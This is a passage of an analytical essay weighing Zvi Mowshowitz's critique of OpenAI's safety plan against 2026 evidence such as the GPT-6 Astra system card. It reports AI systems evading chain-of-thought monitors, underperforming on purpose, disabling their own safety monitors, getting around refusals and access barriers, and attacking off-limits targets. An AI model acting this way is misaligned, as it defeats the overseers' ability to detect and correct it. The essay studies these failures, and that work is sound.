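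Events in 2026 have weakened the case for expecting a long wait. Pachocki writes that models are becoming superhuman at breaking in and out of computer systems, and that agents will be able to reach all but the most secure infrastructure. Adopting AI slowly gives an organisation little protection from an agent that breaks into its systems. In a comment that Mowshowitz reproduces, the philosopher Seth Lazar, once a prominent sceptic, wrote that evidence since GPT-4 had repeatedly proved people like him wrong about the risk of losing control. He still doubts that AI will cause human extinction.

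Pachocki does not assume that people will keep their economic role either. He writes that AI could perform most tasks, and that society must find ways to preserve human agency and "enshrine an intrinsic value to being human", a step that would hardly be needed if people's work still secured their place.

### The three kinds of failure

Mowshowitz accepts that OpenAI's division of failures into misuse, misaligned AI and societal disruption is technically complete. Either a person does something bad on purpose, an AI does something bad that nobody intended, or things turn out badly without anyone doing anything directly bad. He also thinks the list describes today's systems fairly well. But he objects that OpenAI means the list to cover AGI too, while its descriptions of each category leave out much of what he fears.

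Mowshowitz objects to defining misuse by laws and "democratic values". He argues that legislators wrote today's laws for a world where most things take effort and enforcement is patchy. Planning law, for instance, might let any resident object to a new building. If AI lets one resident file a thousand well-argued objections in an afternoon, the system stops working even though nobody has broken the law. Legality is also hardly the main concern in a serious case, such as someone using AI to assemble a new virus.

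He finds "democratic values" no clearer, and asks how personalised propaganda differs from a personalised email written by an AI. He is also wary of separating misuse from use at all, because much of what people ordinarily want to do has side effects that become serious at a large enough scale. OpenAI does include "enabling malicious actors to cause harm at a new scale", which covers the virus without appealing to law, but it includes no similar phrase for the thousand objections.

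OpenAI defines misalignment as behaviour out of line with "relevant human values, instructions, goals, or intent". Mowshowitz points out that if an AI must depart from all four to be misaligned, some failures will count as neither misalignment nor misuse. For example, an AI that faithfully carries out a terrible instruction would not be misaligned. If departing from any one is enough, an AI whose instructions conflict with human values is misaligned whatever it does. The word "relevant" might solve this, but only if somebody decides which values and instructions are relevant.

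He also complains that OpenAI pictures a misaligned AI as acting "on behalf of its user", with unintended results, when such an AI might act against its user or have no user at all. This is only partly fair, because OpenAI gives that as one example and then adds AI that influences people or undermines human control. Mowshowitz admits that undermining control could cover a lot.

Mowshowitz makes a better case about disruption. Social tension, inequality and the rise of authoritarian states are all conflicts among people, in which the worst outcome is that the wrong people end up in charge. He worries more that AIs will outcompete people altogether or that people will lose control of events, which he thinks would be much harder to fix.

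Gradual disempowerment, the fourth danger Mowshowitz wants OpenAI to highlight, can happen without misuse or misalignment. The wholesaler broke no law, and its AI followed every instruction. Mowshowitz calls it "a fortunate fact" that people following their local incentives has mostly led to overall success. That success depended on what people and their technologies were like, and on society's ability to correct mistakes along the way, so it may not continue with AI.

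Human control is one of OpenAI's five principles. But when OpenAI lists dangers, it says that a misaligned AI might undermine human control and doesn't mention that people might give it away. Mowshowitz grants that this second danger may technically be covered already, so his complaint is about emphasis.

The emphasis matters because developers look for the dangers they have listed. A company can test a model for deception or for skill with pathogens before releasing it, but no test of a single model would reveal that thousands of firms were about to dismiss the last employees who understood how the business worked.

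### Coordination and concentrated power

Mowshowitz agrees with OpenAI that coordination is needed, because no firm can solve the problem alone if each gives up human control because its rivals do. He dislikes the word "trade-offs" for decisions that could end in extinction. He also thinks OpenAI has not worked out how democratic decisions would function when AI heavily influences voters and they are not equipped to decide well without it.

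He then answers people who think any power to steer AI collectively is more dangerous than AI itself, because whoever holds that power will abuse it. He argues that if nobody may hold such power, competition will determine what happens and people will end up with no power at all. He predicts that this would end either with everyone dead or with "some force asserting control", the outcome his opponents most want to avoid.

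The argument works against the extreme position he describes, although he names nobody who holds it. It does not answer a more moderate worry about concentrated power, which someone can hold while still wanting coordination. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose policies that restrict powerful AI to a few trusted organisations, partly because those policies concentrate power and create single points of failure. Pachocki also warns of "extreme concentration of power", since a few people with a large computer could soon do what once took thousands of experts.

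A rule that every wholesaler must keep a human buyer would need inspectors and fines, much like the rule about pilots, but it would not give anyone control of AI as a whole. It would be much harder to enforce if the rival were in another country. Mowshowitz admits that coordination on the necessary scale "might be borderline impossible". A large part of the reason is the same competition that makes him doubt AI can remain a tool.

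### Pachocki on tools

"We may be used to thinking of AI as tools," OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, wrote in September 2026, "but some agents will be pursuing their own objectives." He expects these agents to get people to work with them by bargaining, trickery or blackmail.

Mowshowitz quotes the remark in his response. He writes that the tool framing had been "coming on very strong" from OpenAI and elsewhere, although an OpenAI employee known as Roon had opposed it as early as June. He summarises Pachocki's position as "AI will not remain a tool" and hopes that "such messaging is now dead at OpenAI", referring to the tool framing.

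That summary goes a little further than Pachocki does. He writes about "some agents" while discussing what might happen when someone trains a very capable agent to do harm and it goes beyond what its operator intended. He concedes that society will have to deal with AIs that act as independent parties, which Mowshowitz accused OpenAI of leaving out, and that the boundary between misuse and misalignment "will blur", which weakens the 2025 page's division between them. But he does not say that OpenAI's own models will stop being tools. In his account, independent AI results from malice and failed alignment, whereas in Mowshowitz's it results from ordinary firms making sensible decisions.

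Pachocki comes closer to that second route when he writes about AI research. He wants to automate it in a way that keeps people involved and "leaves the future in humanity's hands", and he treats how to do this as an open problem. But OpenAI is pursuing recursive self-improvement to stay at the frontier, and if a rival removed people from its research sooner, OpenAI would have the same reason to remove people from its own.

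## Whether the safeguards would hold for more capable systems

People depend more on an AI's safeguards when they take less part in its work. OpenAI plans to use many layers of safeguards and to look for methods that improve as models do. Mowshowitz supports both plans but doubts they will be enough for much more capable models. OpenAI has since published results that allow a first check of his predictions.

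### How much the extra layers add

Layered safeguards help only if they have different weaknesses. OpenAI believes its safeguards do, writing that each has "unique strengths and gaps", so one should catch a failure that another misses. Mowshowitz thinks defense in depth is almost never a bad idea, but he worries that in a crisis "all relevant correlations go to 1" and the safeguards fail together, as investments that usually move separately can all fall in a crash.

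If a capable model's safety training fails, four layers of protection remain: testing, safeguards that act while the model is in use, monitoring, and investigation and enforcement. A model that can recognise a test and behave well in it can probably also work out what a monitor looks for and what an investigator will believe. Mowshowitz therefore counts the four layers as "maybe one effective 'reroll' at most", meaning one more chance to prevent harm.

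Suppose, for illustration, that training fails 1 time in 10, and each of the four later layers misses a bad model 1 time in 10. If the misses are independent, all five fail 1 time in 100,000. If the four later layers always miss the same models, they catch no more than one layer would, and all five fail 1 time in 100.

Partial overlap is nearly as bad. If a shared cause accounts for half of each layer's misses, it defeats all four later layers 1 time in 20, and everything fails about 1 time in 200. Adding a fifth later layer with the same weakness would hardly change this rate, but halving the shared cause would cut it to about 1 in 400. The example is also optimistic, because it holds each layer's miss rate at 1 in 10, while Mowshowitz expects the rate to rise as models improve.

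The assumption that safeguards fail independently is more plausible when nothing is trying to defeat all of them at once. A scammer who finds a wording that gets past a model's training has learned nothing about how OpenAI investigates accounts, and an agent that deletes the wrong folder by mistake has no reason to hide it from a monitor. Mowshowitz grants that in cases like these, a developer can "fail early, then recover later on".

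OpenAI's comparisons with aerospace and nuclear power fit such cases best, since a reactor does not try to evade inspection. But layers can fail together even without an adversary, as when a single tsunami disabled nearly all the backup generators at Fukushima in 2011. OpenAI tests its safeguards both individually and end to end, which could reveal shared weaknesses, but only through failures that the testers manage to trigger.

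### Methods that scale

OpenAI cites deliberative alignment as an example of a method that scales. OpenAI teaches a reasoning model the company's written safety rules and trains it to think about how they apply before it answers. A model that reasons better should apply the rules better, so the method gets stronger as the model does.

Mowshowitz calls deliberative alignment "great for mundane safety right now" and expects it to keep improving in the short term. He says many present techniques amount to having the AI work out what people meant, which a smarter AI does better. But he predicts disaster if a very capable system optimises hard against any fixed set of rules in situations unlike those it trained on, even if it tries to follow the spirit of those rules.

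Suppose a rule requires an agent to get its owner's approval before signing a contract. A weak model may forget to ask. A more capable one remembers, and understands that it should not split a large contract into small ones to avoid asking. But the people who wrote the rule never considered what happens if another AI handles approvals for the owner and the agent can predict exactly which wording that AI will accept. In that case, an agent under strong pressure to close deals can get every approval it wants without technically breaking the rule.

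Pachocki described a similar weakness in September 2026. One common way to align a model is to reward good behaviour, usually as graded by another AI, while the model learns to achieve goals. He says this works well on average but is brittle, because it depends on how many situations the training covers. Another method is to include good examples in the model's early training data for it to generalise from. Further training on very hard objectives can undo this, since the model may learn to distort its well-meaning thoughts to justify whatever achieves the goal.

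Mowshowitz also worries about using each model to align a more capable one. He thinks developers can hope to copy their understanding from one model to the next but not to improve it, and that "a copy of a copy of a copy" is less precise than the original. If each step preserved 95% of what mattered, for instance, about 60% would be left after ten steps.

The loss is avoidable if people can check each copy against the original. OpenAI's AI-written critiques are meant to help with this, and they work as long as the person can recognise a flaw once the AI points it out. As MIRI notes, OpenAI published that research in 2022 and a year later announced that its current alignment techniques "will not scale to superintelligence" because people could not reliably supervise much smarter systems. The 2025 page cites the research without repeating the warning.

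### Who has to prove what

OpenAI admits that its plan for aligning superintelligence is unproven, and says that evidence from more capable systems could change it. MIRI's writer argues that this puts the burden of proof in the wrong place, because a company that says it is creating something far more intelligent than people, which might cause human extinction, should have to show that it will not.

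Mowshowitz objects more specifically that nobody knows how capable an AI must be to solve alignment or to cause a catastrophe. If causing a catastrophe takes less capability, a developer working toward an AI that can solve alignment will first build one that can cause a catastrophe.

OpenAI's experience in 2026 supports its case for learning by experiment. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model's alignment and monitoring, and then restored limited access. It concluded that the episode "reinforced the value of iterative deployment".

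The episode is good evidence that developers learn things they would not otherwise have learned by using a model. It also shows that OpenAI's tests were inadequate when it began using the model, which did not matter much because the company could pause and try again. MIRI's argument is about a failure that leaves no second try, and a record of recoverable failures provides little evidence about such a failure.

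OpenAI has since accepted part of the burden. Pachocki wants developers to build up safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough, and says confidence in safety must constrain scaling. MIRI's writer would want that argument before the company builds the system.

### Human control and community effort

On human control, OpenAI's page also proposes tools that help people verify, guide and audit what AI does, and models that notice when they are unsure and ask. Mowshowitz approves of these techniques but does not see how they keep people in effective control. He says the techniques are already hard to get right, and that "the full hard problems of control remain unaddressed".

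Altman had similar doubts before he co-founded OpenAI. In a 2015 blog post that MIRI quotes, he considered keeping development on computers with no network connection, requiring a person to approve each round of self-improvement, and having outsiders review the code. He was not very optimistic that any of this would work "for anything except accidental errors". Mowshowitz makes a similar exception for layered defenses.

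Mowshowitz calls community effort another excellent category, though he thinks OpenAI's and Altman's public statements and commitments could be much better. OpenAI's index of safety notes, *Research and releases*, now lists a set of priorities for outside assessments and a framework for reporting misalignment, published with six initial reports.

Apollo Research, an outside safety organisation, also tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo had just three days with the model and could read its reasoning on only two of them.

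### Reading a model's reasoning

OpenAI checks whether its alignment methods work mainly through chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading a model's written reasoning to detect bad intentions or behaviour. If a developer grades only the result, the model has no direct incentive to disguise its reasoning.

Korbak (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, gave two reasons why this had worked. Language models had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, and they were bad at suppressing information even when told to. Korbak, who works at OpenAI, warned that this could stop working if the reasoning drifted away from readable English, if training put direct or indirect pressure on it, or if developers built models that reason without words.

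Less than a year later, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on the method was "progressively diminishing". Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and software tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning unsupervised. Models have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and much smarter even when they don't write any out.

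The system card reports tests that measure the decline. A second model, the monitor, reads part of the record of a task and answers a question about what Astra did. OpenAI's score combines the share of real cases the monitor spots with the share of clean cases it passes. If the score is the product of the two, a monitor that spots 80% of real cases and passes 90% of clean ones scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero.

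Monitors given only the written reasoning did worse with Astra than with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most lengths of reasoning. Astra tends to write less and to leave out the evidence a monitor needs. Most of the gap closes when Astra writes at length, but some remains, including in a test of destructive actions. Monitors given everything also generally did worse with Astra.

Astra also has far more control over its reasoning than Sol. When OpenAI told models to reason in a particular style, such as using only lowercase letters, Astra complied in 60.9% of medium-length samples and Sol in 16.1%.

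OpenAI says its concerns rest largely on tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring, and Astra sometimes succeeded. But monitors also did worse in tests without that instruction. OpenAI warns that if the trend continues, it could soon lose much of its confidence that it can detect misbehaviour. In *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026), Mowshowitz calls this "the wrong tense" because he thinks the results should already have reduced that confidence.

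He also doubts OpenAI's claim that greater intelligence caused the decline. The drop seems too large to him, and he suspects other causes, including recurrent depth, a design technique that lets a model think more before it writes anything. OpenAI says the technique had little effect. Mowshowitz would prefer the cause to be a design choice by OpenAI, because that would be easier to reverse than an effect of intelligence. If rising capability alone is responsible, he thinks reading a model's reasoning is unlikely to remain useful for another year.

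Mowshowitz's prediction that layers would fail together has only partly come true. Monitors that saw only actions did better with Astra than with Sol, though in one test this was because Astra hid a violation less skilfully, not because it tried less. An agent still has to act to destroy something, and a monitor can see that action.

The layers do share a weakness when a model deliberately does badly in a test. The model's actions look like honest failure, and OpenAI found that it probably could not reliably detect deliberate underperformance if Astra tried to hide it. The tests would then understate what the model can do, and the monitor would miss the deception. A model may also remove a safeguard instead of evading it. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had disabled or weakened their own safety monitoring during coding work, as reported in The Korea Times' *OpenAI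 says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026).

### Whether Astra is better aligned

The same system card contains the best evidence against Mowshowitz's pessimism. Astra behaved much better than Sol in almost every comparison OpenAI published, including the following.

| Behaviour tested | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trying to get around a refusal by an automatic reviewer | 5% | 0% | 100% |
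| Trying to get around a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% | 70% |
| Attacking an off-limits system planted as a trap | 55.4% | 0% | 100% |
| Causing harm in simulated office work, without added instructions on when to ask | 18.8% | 3.4% | 82% |
| Serious misbehaviour in 54,218 replayed coding tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% | 53% |

OpenAI built the tests of refusals and warnings after it finished training Astra, so the model could not have trained on them. That is some evidence that good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations, as it must for a method to scale.

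Mowshowitz accepts much of this. In *GPT-6 Astra: The System Card, Alignment and What Comes Next* (2026), he calls Astra's everyday alignment "greatly superior" to Sol's and says he no longer feels nervous about some practical uses. But he denies that such tests show how a far more capable system would behave.

Mowshowitz finds it alarming that the model never misbehaved on the planted trap. Earlier models misbehaved even when they were almost certain to be caught, which gave developers early warning. A model that stops misbehaving exactly where it would be caught may just have learned when to behave. Critics objected that he would have treated any result as bad news. He answered that a reduction of roughly 50% to 75% would have reassured him, but a larger one would have made him more suspicious.

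By that rule, the results for warnings and replayed coding tasks are good news. But the rule is questionable, because a developer that had really fixed the problem would also see a zero. OpenAI partly agrees with Mowshowitz about what the zero can show, saying the result does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real settings.

Tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, give evidence against both sides. In simulated cybersecurity challenges, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly prohibited it. Astra was therefore not reliably aligned, and it also did not always behave well when tested. It often considered that the setting might be simulated, and the institute does not yet know how much this affected its behavior.

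Another weakness of the count of serious misbehaviour is that OpenAI identified cases by reading the models' reasoning, and Astra's reasoning reveals less. Astra also showed signs of knowing it was in a test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model expressed this suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious cases than Sol. The suspicions the models expressed therefore don't explain that difference, but unstated ones could still have contributed to it.

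### Asking AI to solve the problem

Pachocki wants to build an automated AI researcher and work with it on alignment. He says developers have no satisfactory theory of how models generalise from their training, and are unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. If AI is going to do more and more research anyway, he wants it to spend much of that effort on safety.

In September 2026, Mowshowitz called this the worst possible alignment plan. He relies on Yudkowsky's arguments that people cannot tell from an advanced AI's proposals whether acting on them would be safe, and that an AI that understands its situation could choose its proposals to mislead people. If so, developers would have to trust the AI doing the research before it had worked out how to make AI trustworthy.

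Yudkowsky's argument is strongest for faults that people cannot recognise. Once people have described a fault and can measure whether it has shrunk, as OpenAI does when it counts attempts to get around warnings, they can test an automated researcher's fix without trusting the researcher. They could not do this for faults that nobody knows how to measure.

OpenAI's statements suggest that this limit will matter. On its 2025 page, OpenAI says safety is harder to measure than skills such as mathematics, and therefore harder to optimise. Pachocki writes that current methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than others. An automated researcher built with those methods would probably speed up work on capabilities more than work on alignment, unless its developers deliberately held back the capabilities work. Mowshowitz still thinks relying on automated researchers for alignment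 is a terrible plan, but he concedes that it increasingly looks like the only one the world is willing to accept.
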